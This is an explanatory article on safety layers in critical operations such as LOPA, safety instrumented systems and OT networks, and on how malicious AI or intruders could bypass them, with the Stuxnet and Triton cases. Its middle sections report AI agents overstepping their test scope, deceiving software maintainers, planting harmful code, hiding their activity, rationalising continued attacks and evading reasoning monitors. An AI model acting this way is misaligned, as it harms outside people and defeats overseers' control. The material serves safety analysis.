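# Whether malicious AI can bypass safety protocols in critical operations, and how such weaknesses are found

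## How critical operations are kept safe

A critical operation is a process whose failure can injure people or cut off an essential service, such as electricity, drinking water, chemicals, transport or hospital care. Most of these processes involve something that does harm if uncontrolled, such as pressure, heat, poison, high voltage or a moving train. Engineers therefore add safeguards. A safeguard is anything that prevents a dangerous condition or limits its harm, such as an alarm with an operator's response, an automatic shutdown, a relief valve or a written procedure.

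Computers now run many of these safeguards and the equipment underneath them. Engineers call these computers and their networks operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office information technology (IT). OT used to consist of isolated machines with their own hardware and protocols. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how OT has since adopted ordinary operating systems, networking and remote access, and lost much of its isolation in the process. This has raised the worry that outside software, including AI, could reach the safeguards. Much of that worry concerns AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses an action, sees the result and continues towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text to a person, an agent can run programs, log in to other computers and send commands.

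### A heated pressure vessel

A chemical plant might heat liquid in a closed steel vessel by passing steam through a jacket around it. Too much steam raises the temperature and pressure until something bursts. This example simplifies a well-known teaching case from a draft annex to an international safety standard, which Frederickson (2002) circulated in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*. In that case, a batch reactor overheats, ruptures a plastic column connected to it and releases flammable vapour. Four layers of protection stand between a fault in the steam supply and that outcome.

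The first layer is the controller, a small industrial computer, often called a PLC (programmable logic controller), that reads sensors and operates pumps, valves and heaters. In this plant it reads the temperature in the vessel, compares it with a target and adjusts the steam valve slightly. It repeats this cycle at intervals ranging from a few milliseconds to a few minutes. An operator monitors the process on a screen and can change the target. The controller's job is to make the product, and on an ordinary day it is the only one of the four layers that acts.

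When the pressure drifts out of its normal range, a horn sounds, a message appears, and the operator shuts off the steam by hand. The operator matters at least as much as the alarm. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, counts operators as part of the safety-related system wherever safety depends on what they do. Much of its advice on alarms concerns floods of messages that keep operators from spotting the important one.

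If the operator does nothing or does the wrong thing, the safety instrumented system (SIS) acts. It consists of separate sensors, logic and actuators used only to bring the process to a safe state, which for this vessel means no steam. When the pressure passes a fixed limit, the logic cuts power to a second valve in the steam line, and the valve closes. The system works by cutting power so that a broken wire also shuts off the steam.

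The standard IEC 61511 sets the rules for safety systems in chemical works, refineries and similar plants. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reprints the main part of the 2003 edition. The current edition dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017, according to the International Electrotechnical Commission's catalogue (IEC, 2026). Under the 2003 text, a safety system that has shut a process down must normally keep it shut down until someone resets it. Operators must normally also have a manual means of shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that does not pass through the system's logic.

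The last safeguard is the relief valve, a mechanical device that opens when the pressure inside the vessel gets high enough and vents the contents before the vessel can burst. It contains no software, but it can still fail by sticking or plugging, or because someone chose a valve too small for the job. In Frederickson's case, the plant is confident in the valve because it is removed and tested every year, and nobody has found a blockage in fifteen years.

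A cheaper protection, not on the list, is a vessel strong enough to withstand the highest pressure the steam could ever produce. Such a vessel would survive even if every other layer failed. Frederickson's annex puts its chance of failing at one in ten thousand or lower, provided that corrosion does not weaken it. IEC 61511 likewise prefers an inherently safe process, with protective systems to handle whatever danger remains. Plants have many protective systems because a lot of danger does remain.

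### How often a layer fails

Engineers rate a safeguard by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when it is needed. A safety system with a PFD of 0.01 fails one in every hundred times it is needed. The measure suits equipment that is idle most of the time. HSE uses it for safeguards that have to act no more than about once a year, and rates equipment that works continuously by its dangerous failures per hour.

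A safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is never zero, because faults can stay hidden while it waits to be used. A valve that has rusted open, for example, looks the same as a healthy one until it has to close. Maintenance staff look for such faults with a proof test, in which they trigger the safeguard on purpose and repair what they find. If hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per year and staff test every T years, a fault goes undiscovered for half a test interval on average, and the average PFD is roughly λ × T / 2. A valve that develops a dangerous fault once in fifty years and is tested every year has a PFD of 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01. Testing the same valve only every five years raises its PFD to about 0.05.

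IEC 61511 builds on the general standard IEC 61508, and both sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC (2022), an overview of IEC 61508, expresses each level as a factor by which the function reduces risk. The function's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the reciprocal of that factor.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduces the frequency of the accident by |
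|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

In an IEC example, a hazard would kill one person about every ten years. A SIL 1 function with a risk reduction of 80 cuts that to about once in 800 years, but the accident would be just as severe. SIL 4 is rare in the process industry, and under IEC 61511, designers whose analysis calls for it should consider changing the process or adding other layers of protection. A SIL applies to a whole function, from sensor through logic to valve, so a certificate for one component is little evidence that the function meets its level. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition of IEC 61508, the general standard.

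Figures such as a PFD of 0.01 work well for random hardware failures, the wear and breakage that occur at a steady rate across thousands of similar parts. They work badly for what the standards call systematic failures, which come from a wrong specification, a software error or a careless modification. IEC cites an HSE study of 34 control-system incidents that traced 44 per cent to the specification and another 20 per cent to changes made after the plant had started up. More than 60 per cent of the failures were present before the equipment went into service. The sample is small, and a larger one could easily give different percentages. But IEC 61511 also states that nobody can predict systematic failures statistically, because nobody can predict the events that lead to them.

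### Multiplying the layers

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the method that Frederickson's annex sets out, combines the separate numbers into one. A team that includes an operator, a process engineer, a control engineer and a maintenance technician picks a single accident and a single cause. The team estimates how often the cause occurs, then multiplies by the PFD of each layer that could still stop the accident. For the heated vessel, with a failure of the steam control as the cause, the sum is:

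0.1 per year (control failure) × 0.1 (alarm) × 0.01 (safety system) × 0.01 (relief valve) = 0.000001 per year

The control fails once in ten years. The operator catches nine of every ten failures, so the safety system has to act once in a hundred years. The safety system misses one in a hundred of those, so the relief valve has to open once in 10,000 years. The valve also fails one time in a hundred, so the vessel bursts once in a million years.

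All four inputs are ordinary values. Under IEC 61511, no one may assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so the lowest rate allowed is about 0.09 failures a year, which rounds up to 0.1. HSE gives 0.1 as the typical chance that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action, and 0.01 as the best that exceptional care can achieve. The value for the safety system is at the most reliable end of the SIL 1 range. The relief valve's 0.01 matches a table from AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, which offers it for first-pass screening and assumes sound design and regular inspection. The same table reports values from industry and the literature from 0.1 down to 0.00001, so a particular valve could be ten times worse or far better.

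The operator's figure of 0.1 is probably the least reliable. Frederickson's annex lists an error rate of 0.01 for a trained person under no stress and between 0.5 and 1 for a person under stress. A control room is stressful when a vessel is heading towards rupture. If the operator's figure is 0.5, the million years become 200,000.

Frederickson's total for a steam control failure is a hundred times lower, at once in a hundred million years, because the annex multiplies by two more factors of 0.1. These are the chance that the escaping vapour ignites and the chance that someone is nearby. Both concern what happens after the rupture, and the vessel calculation leaves them out. The annex also applies the alarm's factor of 0.1 to a steam fault, although its alarm measures the flow of cooling water, which a steam fault may not affect. That looks like a mistake, because a layer reduces the risk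 only from causes it can detect. The alarm in the example here measures the pressure in the vessel itself.

Whether the controller counts as a layer of protection in the risk calculation depends on what fails first. If the cooling water fails, a healthy controller will detect the rising temperature and cut back the steam, so it counts as a layer with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. If the initial failure is in the controller itself, it doesn't count. IEC 61511 also limits an ordinary control system to a risk reduction factor of less than ten, however reliable it has been, unless its builders design it to the full safety standard.

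All of this assumes that the safeguards are independent, meaning that one fault or intrusion cannot disable two of them together. The probability that two layers both fail is the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. LOPA uses the second layer's ordinary PFD for the second factor, which is correct only if the first layer's failure doesn't change the probability that the second fails.

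Ordinary plant conditions can break the independence of the safety layers in many ways. Under IEC 61511, designers should consider whether the material that plugs a relief valve might also plug the safety system's sensors. If the relief valve is always blocked when the sensors are, the last factor of 0.01 becomes 1, and the vessel bursts once in 10,000 years, even though every component still has the PFD on its data sheet. A shared power supply can also make layers fail together, as can a technician who calibrates two sensors with the same faulty gauge. A deliberate intruder can also cause several layers to fail together, and failure-rate tables don't include intruders.

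Frederickson's annex includes a safeguard in its risk multiplication as an independent layer only if it cuts the risk at least tenfold, targets one specific hazardous event, does not depend on the other layers, can be relied on to do its job and can be tested regularly. The team in the annex's example accepts the cooling-water alarm because its sensor feeds a different controller from the one that regulates the temperature. The team also adds a safety function cheaply by using the control system's existing pressure sensor, which has its own alarm. This sharing does not affect the annex's calculation, which counts the cooling-water alarm and not the pressure alarm. If a plant counted the pressure alarm instead, a single stuck sensor would disable both the alarm and the safety system.

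HSE's remedies are physical separation, separate utilities and different technology for different layers. The relief valve is the best example of different technology. It shares no electronics with the other three layers, so very few of their failures can spread to it.

Nobody can check a figure of one in a million years against experience, but plant operators can check some of the factors behind it by counting control failures and recording proof tests. Whether those factors are independent is much harder to observe, and the final number is no more reliable than the engineering judgement used to produce it.

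### From the office to the valve

Plant engineers commonly describe their networks with the Purdue model, which has levels running from the physical equipment up to the business systems. The descriptions below follow joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies.

| Level | What sits there | In the vessel example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | The temperature sensor and the steam valve |
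| 1 | Local controllers | The controller that moves the steam valve |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | The operator's screen and its alarms |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The "historian", a database of past readings |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Production planning, accounts, email |

The relief valve is not in the table because it has no network connection. Safety systems vary in how separate they are from the control system. NIST notes that the safety system was traditionally stand-alone, with no link to the controls, and that some newer products combine the two so that the safety system can report its status to the control system. *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes a range of designs, starting with two physically separate networks. In more integrated designs, control and safety keep separate logic but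 share a network, and sometimes the engineering workstation that staff use to program both. In the most integrated designs, they share the logic as well. Each step toward integration saves money and effort, and increases what the two systems share.

Plant operators have reasons to connect the upper levels with the lower ones. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with seven partner agencies, mentions real-time analytics, predicting maintenance needs and remote administration. Managers want production figures, and a compressor's manufacturer wants to diagnose it from another country.

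A well-designed plant has a buffer zone, called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), between levels 3 and 4. Firewalls on either side stop traffic from passing directly between office and plant. The historian sends production figures to a server in the DMZ, where office staff can read them. A supplier's technician who needs to reach a controller logs in to an intermediary machine in the DMZ, which checks the technician's identity, records the session and relays the connection. NCSC also recommends that every connection start from inside the plant, so that no port is open to outside connections, and that staff switch links on only when they need them. NCSC presents these as goals rather than minimum requirements, so some plants may not meet them.

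Critical operations are hard to secure in large part because their equipment is old. Industrial equipment stays in service far longer than office computers, and NCSC warns that plant networks often contain products whose makers no longer issue security updates. Installing an available update can mean stopping a process that runs day and night. NIST observes that operators often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead, and that restarting a machine is usually unacceptable. As a result, a plant can take months to fix a weakness that an office would fix in an afternoon.

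### Safety and security

Two professions work to keep critical operations safe. Functional safety engineers handle the protection of people and property that depends on equipment responding correctly to a dangerous condition, such as a stuck valve. Security engineers protect systems and data against deliberate interference, such as someone causing the valve to stick. Unlike an equipment fault, an attacker who is blocked at one point may look for the next weakest one.

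English has separate words for safety and security, but Chinese uses *anquan* for both. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) argues for separating the two ideas. According to the paper, a security problem can invalidate a safety argument without itself being a safety problem. In the vessel example, a stolen password harms nobody by itself, but if it lets a stranger reprogram the safety system, the 0.01 in the calculation is no longer valid.

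The two aims can also conflict. Locking a computer after several wrong passwords is good security in an office, but doing the same to an operator's screen during an emergency could lead to deaths. NIST's rule for such cases is that no security measure may impair safety.

The standards still treat functional safety and cybersecurity largely separately. The draft of the new IEC 61508 that BSI, the British standards body, published for comment refers readers to other documents for cybersecurity and for how to coordinate the two. Practice may lag further behind. In *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2026), a study of Croatian firms that build and connect control systems, one specialist interviewed said that companies handle functional safety well, with regular training and projects, but that their awareness of cybersecurity is "significantly lower". This is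 one person's view from one country, but it fits the history, since safety engineers have had decades of accidents to learn from and most plants have never knowingly faced an intruder.

### Hospitals, railways and aircraft

Other critical operations have their own versions of these layers. A hospital infusion pump can store dose limits and sound an alarm or refuse to run when a nurse enters a rate far above them. Railway interlocking prevents a signaller from clearing two trains onto conflicting routes. On many airliners, flight-envelope limits restrict the pilot's commands to what the aircraft can do without stalling or breaking up. But stopping is not always a safe state. The steam can be shut off and a train can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying and a patient may need the drug, so safeguards in those settings often have to keep something running correctly, which is harder than shutting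 it off. Most of the public evidence on AI, however, concerns industrial plants.

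## What counts as malicious AI

People use the phrase "malicious AI" for three situations. A person may use AI in an attack, an AI agent may take harmful steps that nobody asked for, or an intruder may tamper with or deceive a plant's own AI.

Suppose the pressure in the heated vessel is climbing because too much steam is entering the jacket. A criminal may have used an AI agent to break into the controller. The plant's engineers may have told an agent to raise output, and it overrode a limit on the steam valve. Or an intruder may have fed false temperatures to a program that recommends steam settings, so the program worked as designed but recommended too much steam. The program may also have made that mistake without any malice involved, because it had no data on batches like this one.

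| What happened | Who wanted harm | Who is answerable | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person attacked with AI | The attacker | The attacker | Filters in the AI product, defences on the plant's network |
| An agent took harmful steps unasked | No person | Those who trained it, set its task and gave it access | Less access, clearer limits, better training |
| An intruder corrupted the plant's AI | The intruder | The intruder, and perhaps whoever left the AI exposed | Protection of the AI's data and software |
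| The AI was wrong | Nobody | Its designers and whoever approved its use | Testing, limits on what the AI can change |

Real events can fall under more than one row. In AI-assisted attacks such as the intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, a person uses the AI, and the FBI has found that people still choose the targets. But a criminal could tell an agent to find anything worth a ransom, and the agent could break into a water works the criminal had never heard of. The agent would then have selected the particular harm, although the criminal intended harm from the start. It seems fair to blame the criminal for all of it, as one would blame an arsonist for a fire that spread to the house next door.

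### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, disclosed in August 2026 that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff were comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack and defence. Seven models worked on them in 122 runs, and in each run an agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. Staff gave the agents open internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

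In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. One maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

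According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These rates can't be applied to a plant, because the filters were off and the assigned task was itself a cyberattack. The runs were also not fully independent, since later agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left in public.

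The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert had stopped every run and isolated the machines. UK AISI accepts that live monitoring of this test, which nobody had built, could have caught the behaviour sooner.

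The test was partly at fault. A mistake in some prompts led agents to conclude wrongly that they had to go beyond the challenge's intended scope to solve it. No one had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, either. The institute says it had thought such instructions unnecessary because the models' training was supposed to cover this. But in some runs an agent overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended, so these flaws don't explain everything.

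The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It then made three changes. Staff now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. New monitoring can flag or block an action during a test. The institute also designs its tests assuming that a capable model may exceed its remit, and checks that each task can be solved within the rules. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

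### Error or recklessness

A program that is merely wrong should do better once it has the right information. This gives a rough test for telling error from malice, and researchers have run versions of it by replaying incidents with the evidence changed.

Anthropic did this for some earlier incidents, in which its models attacked real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In its written reasoning, it identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Its behaviour looks mostly like mistaken identity, although it almost never checked its assumption, and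 it deleted real records.

An unreleased research model is harder to classify. It tested whether its surroundings were real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It later recognised that the systems were real and stopped attacking them. In most replays, however, the same model carried on attacking, so the one run in which it appeared to correct its error was weak evidence of how it usually behaves.

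Mythos 5 did worse in its own incident in that group. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on the AISI incident, using simulated replays that could not affect anything real. They restarted the agent just before its most serious step and added facts to its notes showing that the software maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four such facts, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. With sixteen, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

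An AI that was merely mistaken about the maintainer would have stopped much earlier. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer wasn't, and every clearly bad reason they found supported carrying on. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task, but they admit that motives are hard to analyse, and much of their evidence is text the model produced.

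In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, although GPT-6 Astra usually wrote in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Anthropic's later models tried this in at most 1 per cent of runs, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

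In one hard-to-classify case outside any test, a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to force a change of mind. Anthropic treats this as a warning sign of agents acting against people's wishes. If the agent's owner had asked for the article, this would be an ordinary case of a person misusing AI, even though the article could have been identical. The victim of a harmful act often can't tell from the act alone whether a person told the AI to do it.

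The categories can also overlap within one incident. Some of the AISI agents' messages targeted other people's AI coding tools. If those messages had worked, the tools would have been deceived by another AI that nobody had told to deceive.

### Whether "malicious" is the right word

In everyday use, an act is malicious if the person doing it wants to cause harm. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, who work on cyber security and AI at the University of Surrey, object to applying that kind of language to software. In *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, they argue that even "motivated reasoning" and "willing" are misleading, because people created the incentives and the models did what their training had optimised them to do once the normal route was blocked.

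The best reason for this view is that it identifies the people who can fix the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) offers good evidence for it. During a review in the spring, the company flagged more than 10 per cent of its training exercises for faults, including some that a model could pass by cheating. It then deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, did not misbehave as badly. If developers can produce such behaviour through training, they can be held responsible for it, and calling the machine malicious may distract from their responsibility.

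Inferring a state of mind from what a model writes is also risky. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about belief based only on the model's own statements. A claim that a model wanted to hurt someone would need better evidence than the model's own statements.

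The opposing view defines malice by conduct, so that an agent is malicious if it pursues a goal by harming people and continues despite clear evidence of the harm, whatever is going on inside it. The best reason for this view is practical, since a defender can observe what an agent does but not what it intends. The AISI agent did what a human attacker would do. It kept looking for new routes, and when someone challenged its code in public, it changed its earlier activity to look harmless. The Record notes that the agent's main strategy was to deceive people, whereas the earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved only attacks on systems. The replays by Järviniemi and colleagues are probably the strongest support for this view, although the researchers do not call the model malicious.

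Without the condition about evidence, this definition would count a badly tuned controller as malicious, since such a controller also pursues a target and can heat a vessel until it bursts.

"Reckless" seems to describe the AISI agent more accurately than "malicious" in the everyday sense. The institute concluded that the agent acted as it did to complete its assigned task. Harm was a means to that end, and nothing published so far suggests that it was the aim. But a plant would have to defend against such an agent much as it would against a hostile person, so the definition based on conduct is more useful for judging whether AI could defeat a plant's safeguards. The everyday meaning matters more for deciding whom to blame.

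### What the cause changes

Prevention depends heavily on the cause. After the incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default, confirm that every task has a solution, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions of the test. These are sensible precautions against an agent that exceeds its task. But prompt wording doesn't stop criminals, because they write the prompts themselves. It also doesn't help with a program that is fed false temperature readings, because the program can follow every instruction and still recommend too much steam.

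A safeguard can often work regardless of what caused the danger. A relief valve opens at a set pressure, whether a thief, an agent or a software error let in the steam. UK AISI applies the same principle to its own tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

Protection is weaker when it depends on judging an agent's intentions. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident it had investigated because they accepted the claim in the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

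The cause does matter when it can also disable the safeguards. A faulty program that can only move the steam valve leaves the alarm, the safety system and the relief valve as reliable as before. A hostile person, or an agent that keeps looking for a way round obstacles, may interfere with several of them. The AISI agent tried to deceive people, and one of the safeguards in the vessel example is the operator. If an attacker deceives the operator and also reprograms the safety system, the operator's probability of failure rises from 0.1 to 1 and the safety system's from 0.01 to 1. Only the relief valve is then left to prevent a rupture.

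## What it means to bypass a safeguard

In the widest sense, a safeguard is bypassed whenever the dangerous condition it was meant to prevent arises anyway. Deceiving an operator and reprogramming a safety system are both ways of doing this. The safeguard may appear to be in working order throughout. For example, a heated vessel could burst even though its second steam valve works, because the valve never received the signal to close.

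### Four kinds of bypass

The most direct kind of bypass disables the safeguard so that it cannot act when danger arrives. Intruders linked to Iran did this to industrial controllers in the United States in 2026. The FBI, CISA and other agencies reported in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that the intruders' changes had disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without any warning to operators. At one site, the altered program kept doing its normal work but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. Some victims lost production and money. The advisory does not attribute any of this to AI. In December, Industrial Cyber Brief's *CyberAv3ngers now target safety controls on exposed controllers* (2026) summarised the security group Unit 42's finding that an Iranian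 group had moved from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls.

A safeguard can also work exactly as designed but act on false information. If the pressure reading sent to the safety system stays normal while the real pressure climbs, the system will not cut the steam.

Sometimes the danger is one the designers didn't build the safeguard to catch. A wrong ingredient that corrodes steel could weaken the vessel until it burst at an ordinary pressure. The alarm, the safety system and the relief valve respond only to high pressure, so none of them would act, even if nobody had tampered with them.

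Finally, someone or something may lead people to override a safeguard that is working correctly. An operator whose screen shows a normal temperature may blame a pressure alarm on a faulty sensor and silence the alarm. A supervisor who thinks a safety function keeps tripping for no reason may switch it off to keep production going.

Proof tests, which plants rely on to find ordinary hidden faults, are much less use against some of these:

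| Kind of bypass | On the heated vessel | Would a yearly proof test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the safeguard | The safety system no longer closes the steam valve | Yes, if the test covers the whole function, but perhaps months too late |
| False information | The safety system receives a normal reading while the pressure climbs | Only if the reading is also false during the test |
| A danger outside the design | Corrosion weakens the steel at normal pressure | No, because the safety system meets its specification |
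| People override it | The operator silences a genuine alarm | No, because the alarm works |

None of the four requires an intruder. An engineer can delete a line of shutdown logic by accident, and designers overlook dangers. But an intruder can cause any of the four deliberately, and can combine them.

### Random failures and authorised overrides

A steam valve that rusts open also leaves the vessel unprotected, so it fits the wide definition of a bypass. The safety system's probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 already allows for faults like rust, but not for somebody deleting the shutdown logic.

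Engineers also use "bypass" for a routine part of maintenance, which would be more clearly called an "authorised override". Technicians who recalibrate a pressure sensor on a running plant usually have to switch off the safety function that depends on it, because their work would otherwise shut the plant down. In a well-run plant, someone approves this in advance and sets a time limit, and staff monitor the pressure by other means and record when the function is switched back on.

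The risk from an authorised override depends on how long it lasts. Eight hours a year is about 0.0009 of the year, which barely changes a PFD of 0.01. If technicians forget to switch the function back on and nobody notices for a month, the function is unavailable for about 0.08 of the year. Its PFD for that year rises to roughly 0.09, nine times the original figure, even though every component is in good condition. An override has the same effect whether a technician gives the command or an intruder does so with the technician's password, so the plant needs a way to check each override against an approval.

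### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was malicious software built to damage the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. It had two quite different versions. Langner (2013), a specialist in industrial control security, reconstructed both in *To Kill a Centrifuge* from the code and footage of the plant.

Natanz enriched uranium in thousands of obsolete centrifuges that broke frequently. Iran's engineers accepted the breakages and built a protection system that isolated failing centrifuges and vented excess gas pressure so the rest could keep running. Langner argues that Iran could not have sustained enrichment without this system.

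The earlier version of Stuxnet attacked this protection system. It made the gas pressure in the centrifuges rise while the operators' screens and the alarm software showed normal operation. The plant's protection program kept running, but it received false readings and could not control the valves. Langner thinks that the attackers wanted the rotors to wear out early, and that they avoided a spectacular failure because it would have led Iranian engineers to the cause.

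The later version, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors and left the protection system alone. If a rotor cracked, the protection system would isolate that centrifuge, as designed, but it could do little to stop the speed control from breaking more of them.

How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That was more than they expected, even for such an unreliable type, and they considered Stuxnet a possible cause. Langner is more cautious because no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and the trouble at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause.

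However much damage was done, operators need at least one source of information that does not pass through the computers they are checking. At Natanz, this could have been the sound of the centrifuges. Langner points out that the later attack slowed whole groups of them almost to a stop and sped them up again, which staff without ear protectors should have heard. Designers also need to consider what happens if the control system itself gives harmful commands, since a list of worn parts and operator errors will not include that.

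Someone submitted a sample of the earlier version of Stuxnet to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. The later version spread more widely and drew attention, and it still contained the old attack code, unused. According to The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013), the earlier attack would never have come to light without the later one. The public record of attacks on safeguards includes only those that someone noticed, so the stealthiest attacks are the least likely to be in it.

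### Triton

The protection system at Natanz mainly protected machines and production. In 2017, intruders reached a safety system at the Petro Rabigh refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. This system was designed partly to keep people alive. Researchers call the intruders' malware Triton.

The intruders were in the company's office network by May 2017, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022). In early June, one of the plant's safety controllers shut down unexpectedly and the refinery stopped. E&E News later reported that the manufacturer's specialists ran tests on site and took the controller back to their laboratory, but found nothing very unusual. They blamed a mechanical fault. The refinery restarted after a week, and the intruders had two more months.

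On the evening of 4 August, six safety controllers triggered another shutdown. Control room engineers saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. The trouble was in the safety system, whose controllers have duplicate processors that check one another's programs. The programs no longer matched. The FBI explains in *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) that bugs in the malware caused the anomaly and that the controllers responded by putting the plant into a safe state. Investigators then found the malware and the attackers still inside the network. The refinery was shut down for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue.

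The shutdown that exposed Triton followed from an old rule of safety design that a system should stop the process if it cannot confirm that it is working. The same rule makes the vessel's steam valve close when a wire breaks. Engineers adopted it to deal with hardware faults, without intruders in mind, but here it led to an intruder's discovery. The rule also causes occasional unnecessary shutdowns, and managers under pressure to produce may be tempted to disable such checks.

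The attack failed largely because the attackers made mistakes, and with better software they might have kept their access for years. The FBI says that Triton gave them complete remote control of the safety system and could have led to deaths if the plant had then entered an unsafe state. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that they designed it to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing to run normally. People involved in the investigation told E&E News that the intruders had not meant to set off the August shutdown and wanted to keep their access for later.

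Triton was therefore an unfinished bypass, because the intruders had gained control over a safeguard but no dangerous condition had arisen for it to stop. CISA's *HatMan* (2017), named after another label for the same malware, says the attack put at risk the ability of a process to fail safely. If pressure had risen by chance somewhere in the refinery that July, the staff would have been relying on safety controllers that the intruders could alter.

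Other plants can probably learn the most from the June shutdown. Analysts told E&E News that it was a missed chance to catch the intruders. Idaho National Laboratory later counted 41 signs of the attack before the August shutdown, and judged that staff were more likely to notice 14 of them. Investigators who look only for worn parts will not find an intruder, so security staff as well as mechanics should investigate any unexplained shutdown of a safety system.

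Some of the weaknesses were ordinary. E&E News reports that the intruders could alter only the controllers that staff had left in programming mode. These controllers have a physical key switch, and turning it out of programming mode would have blocked the change. The intruders also reached the safety system through the refinery's main control system. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* reports that the two systems were in some way integrated. The FBI now recommends that safety systems have an isolated network, that the workstation used to program them connect to nothing else, and that operators' screens show an alarm whenever a key is in the programming position.

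The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute and has charged one of its employees, Evgeny Gladkikh. Prosecutors also allege that the group studied similar refineries in the United States in 2018 and tried and failed to break into their owner's computers. No court has tested these allegations.

### The weaknesses behind a bypass

Attacks on safeguards rely on a fairly small set of weaknesses. Some mainly affect how often an intruder gets in, and others affect how much protection is left afterwards.

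Exposed equipment belongs to the first group. A controller that accepts connections from anyone on the internet is no longer protected by the network levels above it. The Iranian-linked intruders of 2026 found their targets by looking for such controllers, and a campaign that began in November 2023 compromised at least 75 devices. Some exposed controllers are connected through mobile-network modems at remote sites, where they are easy to forget.

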